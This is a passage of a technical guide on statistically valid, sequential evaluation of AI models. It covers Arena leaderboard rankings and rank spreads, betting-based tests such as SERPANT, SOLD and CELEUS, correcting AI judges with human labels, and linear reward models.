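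Having several raters judge each prompt can narrow the interval quickly, but that interval applies only to B's win rate on those prompts. A developer who wants to estimate B's win rate on future prompts also has to account for how much the result depends on which prompts were chosen, and will usually learn more from adding a new prompt than from adding another rater to an old one.

The program also assumes that observations within a group are interchangeable and arrive in random order. Repeated runs of one model on one question come close to this, but raters have lasting habits, such as preferring long answers, that make their votes correlated across prompts. The model in optstop has no term for the rater. Batches of votes may also come from one country or one shift at a time. The developer would need to randomise the order in which raters and prompts enter the project and add differences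 between raters to the model. Otherwise, a thousand votes from ten people could produce a narrow interval around the preferences of those ten.

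## When are there enough votes to rank AI models?

A developer with twenty models to rank has 190 pairs to compare. If all twenty are equally good and the developer tests each pair once at the 5% level, nine or ten tests will produce a false winner on average. The developer therefore has to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of making even one false claim in the ranking. The pairs that decide the order are also the hardest to separate, because neighbours in a ranking are close in quality. Detecting a win rate of 51% with 80% power takes about 15,500 votes, a hundred times as many as for a win rate of 60%.

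Public rankings can also change within days. A Google model took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a newer Google model took over a day later (Singh, Nan and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers all of its leaderboards, lists new models on 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026. Each new model adds a comparison with every model already on the leaderboard.

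### How Arena ranks models

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the Arena site after its first 240,000 votes. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, so the scores of two AI models can be compared even if the two were never matched directly. It reports the scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 17-point lead means a win rate of about 52.4%.

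Chiang's team originally proposed showing visitors a pair of models more often when it had few votes and an uncertain result. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, typically gives each public model the same chance of appearing, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, listed sampling new and leading models more often as an example of such an adjustment. When Arena calculates the scores, it reweights the votes to stop uneven sampling from distorting the results. Reweighting accounts for how pairs are chosen, but not for decisions about when to check the results or which ones to publish.

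LMArena gives each score a fixed-sample 95% interval, which it now computes from a formula instead of by resampling the votes. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the interval is about ±22 points, even if the opponents' scores are known exactly. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes about 18,500 votes.

Arena uses these intervals to derive a "rank spread", the best and worst rank each model could have. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Suppose three models score 1500, 1485 and 1470, each ±10. The first could rank 1 or 2, the second anywhere from 1 to 3, and the third 2 or 3.

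The 95% confidence level applies to each interval separately, not to the whole table. Suppose twenty models are equally good and have equally wide intervals with independent errors. Even if the results are checked only once, at least two of the intervals will fail to overlap more than a third of the time. The lower-scoring model's rank spread then excludes first place, although all twenty models are tied for first.

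Arena lists a public model once its rating "stabilizes", which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. The older *Chatbot Arena Policy* gave no minimum. Neither policy defines "stabilizes", so an outsider can't calculate how the rule affects the scores. A rule that waits for a score to settle should favour high and low scores about equally, unlike one that stops once a model is ahead. Arena also commits to finishing every test of a public model and publishing the score, so a provider can't halt a test that is going badly. Tests of unreleased models follow different rules.

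### Private variants

A provider can test an unreleased model on Arena under an anonymous label and receive the result privately. Singh and colleagues combined records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. In battles they collected from the site between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. A provider could publish its best variant's score and keep the others private. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

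Reporting only the best of several scores inflates the result through the winner's curse, but the size of this effect is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points in its summary, but its detailed description of the simulation gives about 50 points for twenty variants. Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of the gain came from finding a better model, which Arena considers a proper use of its site.

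Arena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible. If 50 variants are identical and each gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the best score is on average about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the current minimum, it is about 25 points too high.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct, but a provider who can publish the higher score benefits from that noise.

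Arena also argued, correctly, that the bias fades as new votes arrive. If a released model starts with 1,000 votes that make its score 25 points too high, another 9,000 votes reduce the error to about 2.5 points. Leaving out the early votes would remove the error at once. Since September 2025, if Arena first tested a model anonymously, it has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes have come in. Arena had earlier proposed a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes, but its current policy does not specify a number. Providers may still test several variants and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result permanently and to limit the number of private variants, such as to three at a time.

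Betting on each variant would not solve this problem by itself. If all 50 variants are no better than some rival, the probability that at least one of 50 gamblers reaches a wealth of 20 can be far above 5%. A threshold of 50/0.05 = 1,000 would keep it to at most 5%, but choosing that threshold requires knowing there were 50 variants.

### A pair of bets for every pair of models

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the betting test from one pair of models to a whole ranking. For each pair, its method, SERPANT, tests the null hypothesis that the first model is no better than the second and the null hypothesis that the second is no better than the first. Each hypothesis gets its own e-process, so ranking 20 models takes 380 of them.

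As Khosravi and Huo explain, SERPANT controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the 5% equally among the hypotheses, a method called a Bonferroni correction. Twenty models give 380 hypotheses, so a gambler's wealth has to reach 380/0.05 = 7,600 instead of 20 before the method declares a winner. Because wealth grows exponentially, the number of votes needed rises much more slowly than the threshold. At a win rate of 60%, a gambler with the best stake reaches 7,600 after about 444 votes on average, compared with 149 votes to reach 20. With 100 models the threshold is 198,000, which takes about 606 votes.

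Once SERPANT (Sequential E-value Ranking and Pruning via Adaptive Null Testing) has declared some winners, it fills in others by transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. With luck, 19 comparisons between neighbours can settle the order of all 20 models. But those comparisons need the most votes. At a win rate of 52%, reaching 7,600 takes about 11,200 votes. SERPANT therefore chooses comparisons like a tournament, using past results to concentrate votes on the models that are hardest and most important to separate. Settled comparisons need no more votes. Models in undecided pairs stay unranked relative to each other, so the result is a partial order that people can read at any time.

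Choosing the next pair from past votes doesn't break the guarantee, because a gambler whose pair isn't chosen places no bet. But SERPANT also assumes that prompts come independently from one fixed distribution, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out, and on a live site the distribution can change. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons, which contained longer and harder prompts, with more programming. These votes also favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as earlier replies in the chat, so Arena added terms to its Bradley–Terry fit to correct both biases. If B does better on harder prompts, a shift towards them raises its win rate, and a gambler can win money on B even if B is no better on the original mix.

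Transitivity is also an assumption. Raters may prefer A to B and B to C but still prefer C to A, in which case it would be wrong to infer from the first two results that they prefer A to C.

New models are easier to accommodate. An operator who expects never to list more than 500 models can set the threshold for that number from the start, at about five million. Each new model then gets new gamblers, who start with a wealth of 1, and the family-wise error rate stays below 5% no matter when the model is added. At a win rate of 60%, a comparison takes about 766 votes, compared with 444 for a closed list of twenty models. Withdrawn models count toward the 500.

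### Sorting models with chosen prompts

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues at Google aim for a complete ranking with few votes. They use a sorting algorithm to choose which pairs of models to compare. Merge sort, for example, orders short lists and then merges them by repeatedly comparing their top entries. For 46 models, it needs at most 213 of the 1,035 possible comparisons. For each comparison, they collect votes on the pair until a betting test identifies a winner.

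Within each comparison, the method also chooses the prompts. Let π(x) be the probability that a rater prefers B on prompt x, and let ν be the win rate that the gambler on B assumes. Wealth grows fastest on average if the method draws each prompt with a probability proportional to

(intended share of x) × (ν / (1 − ν))^π(x)

Suppose B wins 90% of the time on half the prompts and 30% on the other half, so its overall win rate is 60%. With ν = 0.6, the method draws the first kind of prompt 56% of the time. As before, reweighting the wealth keeps the game fair. It slightly reduces the gains on prompts where B usually wins and reduces the losses on the other prompts, so that both kinds contribute equally to growth. The growth rate rises from 0.020 to 0.0275 per vote, so reaching a wealth of 20 takes about 109 votes instead of 149.

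The calculation needs π(x), which nobody knows in advance, so the method has a language model predict the preferences from the text of the prompts and earlier results. The gambler on A needs the opposite selection of prompts, so the method gives more weight to the selection of whichever gambler is ahead. Bad predictions waste votes but don't raise the error rate, because the reweighting uses the actual probabilities with which the prompts were drawn.

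In tests on existing datasets, the method for choosing prompts brought a modest benefit, needing fewer votes than random selection in 57% to 59% of trials. Choosing the prompts on which raters seemed most likely to disagree did worse than random selection on all three datasets. Comparisons between evenly matched models are informative for estimating Bradley–Terry scores, but a prompt that splits raters evenly gives little evidence about which model wins overall.

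Sorting and stopping each comparison early saved more votes. The method also allows a higher error level for pairs that need many votes to settle. With quicksort, another sorting algorithm, this reduced the share of votes used on the LMArena data from 15.0% to 9.7%. The next table gives the results for this version. Agreement is the average share of votes that match the ranking, with every pair of models counting equally. A random ranking gets about 50%.

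| Dataset | Models | Share of labels used | Agreement | Agreement of Bradley–Terry with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The lowest share comes from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so the range for human votes is about 10% to 22%. On the LMArena data, the method improved on a random ranking by 87% as much as the full dataset allowed.

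These savings came with a weaker guarantee than SERPANT's. The experiments set the error level at 5% for each comparison, and 213 comparisons at that level could produce about ten wrong winners on average. The method can guarantee the whole ranking if the error levels of all pairs that the algorithm might request add up to 5%. The ranking then has a 95% probability of matching the one that the same algorithm would produce from the true winner of every pair. But the votes contained many cycles, and different sorting algorithms can rank the models in a cycle differently even when every pair's winner is correct.

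The guarantee also holds only if the votes reach the threshold. A sorting algorithm needs an answer to every comparison, even if the votes run out first. In the Preference Proxy Evaluations data, which had fewer than 100 votes for each pair, the betting test identified the right winner in about 86% of comparisons.

The strict assumption about raters is that each prompt has one fixed probability that a rater prefers B, and that earlier votes don't affect it. A pool of raters whose tastes change during the project violates this assumption, as does one person who judges many prompts in a row.

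### Ranking on shared questions

Many leaderboards rank models by their average score on the same test questions, rather than by votes. A hard question tends to lower every model's score, so the scores are not independent. Khosravi and Huo's rank confidence sequences allow for any such dependence. For each ordered pair of models, a gambler bets that the first will outscore the second on the next question. If both get it right or both get it wrong, the gambler neither wins nor loses money, apart from an adjustment when the benchmark has a fixed number of questions.

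The method then considers every possible ordering of the models, including ties. Three models have 13 orderings and eight have 545,835, so for long lists the method uses a shortcut or an optimisation program. If the true ordering is A best, B second and C third, the gamblers who bet on B over A, C over B and C over A all play games that are fair or unfavourable to them, so the average of their wealths is an e-process. The method rules out this ordering when that average reaches 20. It reports only what all the remaining orderings have in common. The report can be false only if the method has ruled out the true ordering, which happens with a probability of at most 5%, so the method doesn't have to divide the 5% among the orderings.

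Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 questions, checking the results 200 times per run. Standard fixed-sample rank intervals, which already correct for the number of pairs, were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. Rank confidence sequences were wrong at least once in 1.6% of runs. With a single planned check, the fixed-sample error rates were below 4%, so the repeated checks caused the high error rates. Exact ties are a hard case, and the fixed-sample error rates under repeated checking fell to 4.6% and 11.7% when the models differed by 0.4 percentage points.

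The same paper replays the results of 395 language models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The method stopped testing each model once it could determine whether the model was in the top three. This took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most of the 395 models are far from third place and drop out early. For the 20 best models alone, it took 31%. A complete ranking takes much longer. Halfway through MMLU, the method had certified 50% of the true differences among the top 20, and on another benchmark, ARC-Challenge, it had certified none.

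Rank confidence sequences don't apply to Arena's votes, because they require each model to answer every question until it drops out. They also require that the set of models be fixed in advance and that the choice of questions not depend on earlier results.

A ranking on fixed questions can also change if the models answer them again. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In nine of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all the runs, always because of three closely matched models. Their method tests average performance over repeated runs of the whole benchmark and certified the order of 41 of the 45 pairs of models after two runs. The guarantee does not extend to new questions.

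### Asking for less than a full ranking

A team that wants the five best models doesn't need to know their order. SERPANT has an extension for this case. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) shows how to divide comparisons among pairs of models to find the top k with as few comparisons as possible when the accepted error is very small.

For shared questions, *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) proposes PACE, which tests each possible top group directly. Suppose the team wants the best two of three models, and A, B and C have averaged 0.80, 0.51 and 0.49 so far. To test whether A and C are the top two, PACE bets that B will outscore C on the next question, leaving out A because its place isn't in doubt. Rank confidence sequences instead average the evidence over many pairs, so weak contradictions can dilute a strong one.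 PACE also chooses which models answer each question, and can bring a model back if its place becomes uncertain again.

Kuang and Xia compared PACE with rank confidence sequences that drop settled models, using six benchmarks with 15 models each. PACE needed 36% to 38% fewer model answers to find the top five. To decide whether one particular model belonged in the top five, it needed 46% to 68% fewer, in tests on the models ranked 1st, 3rd, 8th and 15th. As the gap between the fifth and sixth models approaches zero, the number of answers needed to name the top five grows without limit. A model that is clearly better than both can still be confirmed as a top-five model with a limited number of answers, because PACE doesn't have to find out which of the two is fifth.

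## Can an AI judge replace some of the human labels?

A language model can compare two responses in seconds, at a fraction of a rater's cost. A developer could have an AI judge vote on ten thousand prompts instead of paying for a few hundred human votes. The resulting win rate would be very precise, but it would measure the judge's preferences, which may differ from the raters'.

A judge that is usually right can still put models in the wrong order, as *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the judge gets 80% of the questions right. One model gets those right plus another 5%, and a second gets those right plus another 10%. An answer is marked right when it matches the judge's own, so on the questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers wrong and incorrect answers right. It therefore gives the first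 model 95% and the second 90%, although the second is better. When Llama-3-70B, which answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, judged ten leading models on MMLU, it put them badly out of order. Without further assumptions, a judge would have to agree with the true scores more than 99% of the time to rank two models that differ by two percentage points.

Using several AI judges may not help much, because different language models often make highly correlated errors, according to *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026). The developer still needs some human labels to measure how far off the judges are.

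### Correcting the judge with a random sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a few human labels with many predictions. Applied to votes, the method has the judge vote on every prompt and raters vote on a random subset. Then

estimate = judge's average on all prompts + average of (human vote − judge's vote) on the subset

Suppose the judge picks B on 66% of 10,000 prompts, and raters vote on 400 of them. On those 400, the judge picks B 67% of the time and the raters pick it 61%. The judge overstates B's win rate by about six points, so the corrected estimate is 60%. The correction requires no assumption about the judge. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

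The noise depends on how much the difference between the human and judge votes varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose B's true win rate is 60%, the judge picks B 66% of the time, and the judge agrees with the human vote on 80% of prompts. The variance of the difference is then 0.196, compared with 0.24 for the human votes alone, so the correction reduces the number of human labels needed by about 18%. If they agree on only 70% of prompts, the variance rises to 0.296, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the judge's votes according to how well they predict the human votes. With the best weight, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a third at 80% agreement and by 13% at 70%.

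*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) uses the same correction to give each model a range of possible ranks. The guarantee holds for a single analysis of a large sample, not for checking the results repeatedly as labels come in.

### The limit on savings

If judge votes are free, unlimited and given the best weight, the share of human labels saved equals the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues use this to show that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can save more than half of the human labels, however many votes the judge supplies.

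Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the judge's marks are also right 80% of the time. The most useful judge with that accuracy rejects all the wrong answers (20% of the total) but also rejects another 20% that are right. Half of its rejections are mistaken, which limits the saving to 37.5% of the labels. If both accuracies are 95%, the best possible saving is 47%, and it approaches 50% as both accuracies approach 100%.

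In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, Dorner and colleagues found that using an AI judge rarely cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Larger savings occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This limits the benefit to developers, who most need evaluations of new models that may be better than any available judge.

Preference votes have no answer key, so the number of labels a judge can save depends on how well it predicts raters' votes. If raters and the judge both pick B 60% of the time, the judge has to match 86% of the votes to save half of the labels. The judges in the original MT-Bench study agreed with experts 85% of the time, which would save about 47% of the labels in this example. But some disagreement between raters is unpredictable. If 60% of raters prefer B on every prompt, no judge can predict which prompts will get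 a vote for A, so using one saves no labels.

### An estimate from a single label

A developer who wants to be able to stop at any time needs a correction that works for each label separately. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses one to decide whether an update has improved a model. Each prompt in a fixed pool has an outcome Y, which is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average outcome, θ, is the change in accuracy. The same scheme would work for preference votes, with 1 for B, −1 for A and 0 for a tie.

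Before labelling starts, the judge gives each prompt a prediction m between −1 and 1. The average of these predictions is μ. The method then draws a prompt at random for a person to label. The prompt's relative labelling probability, r, compares its chance of being drawn with its chance under uniform sampling, so a prompt with r = 2 is twice as likely to be drawn. The label gives the estimate

Z = μ + (Y − m) / r

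This estimate is unbiased because r cancels out. A prompt with a small r is rarely drawn, but when it is, dividing by r gives its error more weight. Averaged over all possible draws, the second term equals the average of Y − m over the pool, which is θ − μ, so adding μ gives θ.

For example, take a pool of two prompts with predictions of 0.9 and −0.5 and true outcomes of −1 and 1. The judge is badly wrong about both. Its average prediction is 0.2, and the true average is 0. Suppose the method draws the first prompt a quarter of the time (r = 0.5) and the second three-quarters of the time (r = 1.5). The first gives an estimate of 0.2 − 1.9/0.5 = −3.6, and the second gives 0.2 + 1.5/1.5 = 1.2. The average is

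0.25 × (−3.6) + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0

which is correct. The judge's errors show up only in the large gap between the two estimates.

These estimates can go straight into a betting test. Let δ be the tolerance, the largest change that the developer considers negligible. To test the null hypothesis that accuracy has risen by at most δ, each draw multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(Z − δ)

where λ is the stake. If the null hypothesis is true, Z is at most δ on average, so the bet is fair or unfavourable and the usual threshold of 1/α applies whenever labelling stops. The developer can also change the judge, the labelling probabilities and the stake between draws, based on earlier labels.

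### Why a confident judge still needs checking

One way to save labels is to ask people mainly about prompts on which the judge is uncertain. Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès proposed this for prediction-powered inference in 2024 and called it active inference. To minimise the variance of the estimate, a method should label each prompt with probability proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on it. This rule is called Neyman allocation, and it can be very slow in a betting test.

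The reason is that a stake is safe only if no possible label can make the gambler's wealth negative. Suppose the judge's average prediction is 0.04 and the tolerance is 0.02. On one prompt the judge is almost sure that only the new version is right, so its prediction is 0.98, but an outcome of −1 is still possible. If the relative labelling probability of this prompt is 0.1, that outcome would give

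Z = 0.04 + (−1 − 0.98) / 0.1 = −19.76

The wealth would be multiplied by 1 − 19.78λ, so the stake λ can't exceed about 0.05. If the relative labelling probability were 1, the same outcome would give Z = −1.94, and the stake could be as high as 0.51 unless another prompt limited it further.

The gambler has to choose the stake before the draw, so this one prompt limits the bets on all the others. If the true change in accuracy is 0.04, the logarithm of the wealth grows by at most 0.02λ per draw on average. Reaching a wealth of 20 therefore takes at least 2,960 draws on average with a stake of 0.05, and at least about 290 with a stake of 0.51. The actual number also depends on how much the estimates vary, but the first plan is slow even if the judge is right about every prompt.

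Neyman allocation can produce this situation. Zhou and colleagues compare two prompts. On the first, the judge gives a 99% chance that only the new version is right. On the second, it gives each version a 40% chance of being the only one that is right. Neyman allocation labels the first prompt about a sixth as often as the second, and the first restricts the stake about eleven times as much. The restriction gets worse as the judge becomes more confident.

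Zrnic and Candès guard against unreliable predictions by mixing their rule with uniform sampling, half and half by default when items arrive one at a time. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran that method on a post-election survey and found that purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals. Two more real datasets and a synthetic one showed a similar pattern. The survey intervals involve no bets, so limits on the stake can't explain the result. Choosing items by uncertainty may bring little benefit even without those limits.

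### Has the update improved the model?

Zhou and colleagues call their method SOLD (Sequential Decisions with Optimal Labelling Designs). It decides whether accuracy has improved by more than the tolerance, worsened by more than the tolerance, or stayed within it. Four gamblers share the same labels, each betting against a different claim:

| Claim that the gambler bets against | What SOLD concludes if it rejects the claim |
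|---|---|
| The change is at most δ | improved |
| The change is at least −δ | worsened |
| The change is at least δ | within the tolerance, if it also rejects the next claim |
| The change is at most −δ | within the tolerance, if it also rejects the previous claim |

Each gambler must reach a wealth of 2/α, which is 40 for an error level of 5%. Whatever the true change is, a wrong decision requires rejecting one of two true claims. Each has at most a 2.5% chance of being rejected, so the chance of a wrong decision is at most 5%.

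SOLD chooses the labelling probabilities that should make the wealth grow fastest, given the judge's predictions and the labels so far. For the first claim in the table, each prompt's probability has a floor proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. If the prediction is 0.98, the outcome could be 1.98 lower, so the floor is nearly twice that for a prediction of 0. SOLD raises probabilities above their floors where this helps growth most. It also mixes in some uniform sampling, a quarter at first and less later, to find prompts on which the judge is unexpectedly wrong.

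If the two versions give the same final answer, the outcome is 0 and nobody needs to label the prompt. SOLD also reuses the label when it draws a prompt again, so it often needs fewer labels than draws. Reusing labels makes sense for factual answers. For preferences, a second rater might vote differently, so the conclusion would cover only the votes already recorded for the pool.

In theory, as the accepted error level approaches zero, no procedure that bets on the same estimates needs fewer draws on average than SOLD. Zhou and colleagues also tested SOLD at a 5% error level, in simulations with 3,000 prompts and on real answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The next table gives each method's average number of labels relative to SOLD. All the methods use the same betting rules, and none recalibrates the judge during labelling.

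| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform sampling, corrected judge | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman allocation, half uniform | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Uniform sampling, no judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Most of the saving came from using the judge's predictions in the estimate. Choosing the prompts well added less, and choosing them by Neyman allocation was worse than having no judge. In the hardest simulated case, improving the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% raised the number of labels Neyman allocation needed from 1,426 to 2,743. SOLD needed 518 labels with the more accurate judge.

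The MMLU-Pro savings are well above Dorner and colleagues' limit because the judge was much stronger than the models. Claude Opus 5.5 judged four updates of older Llama and Mistral models without seeing the answer key. When only one version was right, Claude's prediction favoured the correct one about 98% of the time. The answer key supplied the labels, in place of an expert checking each answer. A developer testing a new leading model wouldn't have a judge so far ahead of it.

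EVOUNA, the other real dataset, contains human judgements of whether answers from five question-answering systems were correct. One of the updates was from ChatGPT to GPT-4. The judge, which combined two language models that could see reference answers, agreed with the human annotators on 95.1% of answers. Uniform sampling without a judge needed an average of 2.39 times as many labels as SOLD across 16 combinations of update, question set and tolerance. SOLD needed the fewest labels of any method in 12 of the 16.

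SOLD still needed many labels when the true gain was close to the tolerance. In the four EVOUNA cases where the update had improved the system, the gain exceeded the tolerance by only 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. Labelling every question on which the two versions' answers differed would have taken only 1.94 times as many labels as SOLD used. SOLD made no wrong decisions on either real dataset.

Inaccurate probabilities from the judge can also waste labels. In simulations with a very overconfident judge, SOLD needed almost twice as many labels as a version that recalibrates the judge's probabilities as labels arrive. Recalibration increased the number of labels needed by 6% on average on EVOUNA, where the original probabilities worked well, and reduced it by 14% on MMLU-Pro.

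### Estimating one model's accuracy

A developer may want a confidence sequence for a single model's accuracy instead of a decision about an update. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build one using predictions from earlier models' results on the same questions. They pick questions to make the wealth grow fastest against the two ends of the current interval, which should narrow the interval quickly.

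Hsu and Shekhar's experiments used simulated models on 500 questions. With the betting method, choosing questions this way did much worse than uniform sampling in one test, even though the method was given the true probability of a correct answer to every question. In five other settings, which used predicted probabilities, no way of choosing questions was always best, and betting with uniform sampling was competitive in all of them. Hsu and Shekhar report no overall percentage saving.

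The limits on the stake may be part of the explanation. In the tests with predictions, the growth-based rule included 5% uniform sampling, and the program capped the stake as if some question received only its share of that 5%. When testing a candidate accuracy of 50%, the cap is about 0.05, compared with 0.67 under uniform sampling. SOLD calculates its limit from the actual labelling probabilities and possible outcomes, so it can often bet more.

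Hsu and Shekhar also tested bets based on likelihood ratios. These bets don't divide by the labelling probability, so rarely checked questions cause less trouble, but wrong predictions slow these bets down more. The experiments don't fully implement the guarantee for either method, because the program checks only a grid of 200 or 400 possible accuracies. Hsu and Shekhar call this version a heuristic.

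*CELEUS* (2026) reports larger gains from a similar approach. It draws items without replacement, and each new estimate uses the actual results for items already checked and predictions only for the rest. The predictions come from a surrogate, a smaller language model that estimates whether the model under evaluation is right. The experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as surrogates for much larger ones, and labeling stopped when the 95% interval was five percentage points wide. The table gives the median number of labels on three benchmarks. The task in SST-2 is to classify a text as positive or negative, and in AG News it is to identify the topic of a news item.

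| Benchmark | Items in the pool | Standard betting method | CELEUS, no surrogate, uniform sampling | Full CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method used 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard one, but much of that saving didn't come from AI predictions. Compared with the version without a surrogate, the predictions and the choice of items together saved 18%, 37% and 30% of labels. All three savings are below half, as one would expect when the surrogates are weaker than the models they help evaluate.

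The standard betting method is also a slow baseline, in that it needs many labels. If the developer fixes the number of labels in advance, an ordinary 95% interval five points wide needs at most 1,537 random labels and no predictions. A well-tuned confidence sequence from Robbins's normal mixture, which also uses no predictions, needs about 3,700. CELEUS needed somewhat fewer than 3,700 on two of the benchmarks and many more on AG News. The model and the surrogate also had to process the whole pool first.

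Even so, the anytime-valid guarantee matters when the developer stops once the interval reaches a target width. In a simulation designed to test this, an earlier method, Cer-Eval, grouped items using the same results that went into its intervals. Its nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16% of the time, compared with 2% for those from *CELEUS*. Early stopping can still bias the single accuracy figure reported with the interval.

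SOLD's decision applies to the prompts in its pool, while CELEUS widens its interval to cover future prompts from the same source. It allows half of the 5% error for the difference between the pool and that source, which adds

√(ln 80 / (2N))

on each side, where N is the number of items in the pool. For SST-2 this is only 0.6 percentage points. With a pool of 1,000 it is 4.7 points, so the interval stays more than nine points wide even after people have labelled every item. Reaching a width of five points takes a pool of more than 3,500 items, however good the AI's predictions are.

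## When can a simple reward model be trusted?

A developer who is unsure of the win rate between two assistants can collect more votes on that pair. A reward model, however, has to score responses that no rater has seen, so it needs a way to relate them to responses that raters have compared. The simplest way is to score every response on a short list of known features, such as correctness and brevity, with a fixed weight for each. For these linear reward models, statisticians can work out from the labels collected so far which orderings of responses can already be trusted. This is much harder for a neural reward model, which also learns the features.

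### Fitting the weights

Suppose the score of a response is

score = θ₁ × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + θ₂ × (1 if short, otherwise 0)

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·z)), where z = features of B − features of A

and θ·z means θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with feature differences as the predictors. Arena's ranking is the special case in which each feature marks which AI model wrote the response. A developer can also freeze a language model, use the numbers it computes for each response as features, and fit only the final weights.

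Suppose the developer buys 200 labels on pairs of equally long responses where only one is correct, and raters choose the correct one 80% of the time. On another 200 pairs, the responses differ only in length, and raters choose the shorter one 60% of the time. The fitted weights are the log odds, ln 4 = 1.39 for correctness and ln 1.5 = 0.41 for brevity. Nobody has compared a correct but long response with a wrong but short one, but the model can predict the result from the difference between the weights. That difference is 0.98, which means raters should choose the correct response 73% of the time.

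The usual standard error of a predicted score difference is

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ P(1 − P) z zᵀ

and the sum runs over all labelled comparisons. The matrix H measures how much information the labels carry about each weight. In the example its diagonal entries are 200 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 and 200 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48, and the others are zero. The standard errors are 0.18 for correctness, 0.14 for brevity and 0.23 for the predicted contest. All three estimates are more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. A conventional analysis would therefore conclude that raters put correct, short responses first, then correct, long ones, then wrong, short ones, and wrong, long ones last.

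### When earlier answers choose the questions

That analysis assumes that the developer chose the pairs in advance. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) reports two theorems, proved by Tze Leung Lai and Ching-Zong Wei in 1982, that cover ordinary linear regression without that assumption. The fitted weights still converge to the true ones if information keeps accumulating in every direction, and not too much more slowly in the least-studied direction than in the others. The usual confidence intervals need a stricter condition called stability, which requires the information matrix to follow a predictable path, so that repeating the experiment would produce nearly the same mix of questions each time.

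Stability can fail when two options are tied. Khamaru and colleagues simulated an experimenter who usually samples whichever of two equally good options looks better so far, and picks at random 10% of the time. Over 5,000 runs of 1,000 observations, the standardised estimates were far from normally distributed. Early luck decided which option got most of the samples, so how much was learned about each option varied from run to run. This is a problem for labelling projects because they keep going when the options are close.

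*Adaptive Linear Estimating Equations* (2023) describes two ways to correct confidence intervals. One uses the exact rule that chose each question, which analysts often don't know. The other, called online debiasing, adds a correction to the estimate, using weights that depend only on earlier data. *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data* (2023) extends inference that doesn't require stability to a family of models that includes logistic regression. These methods are designed to give correct intervals in large samples at one planned time, not every time someone checks the data.

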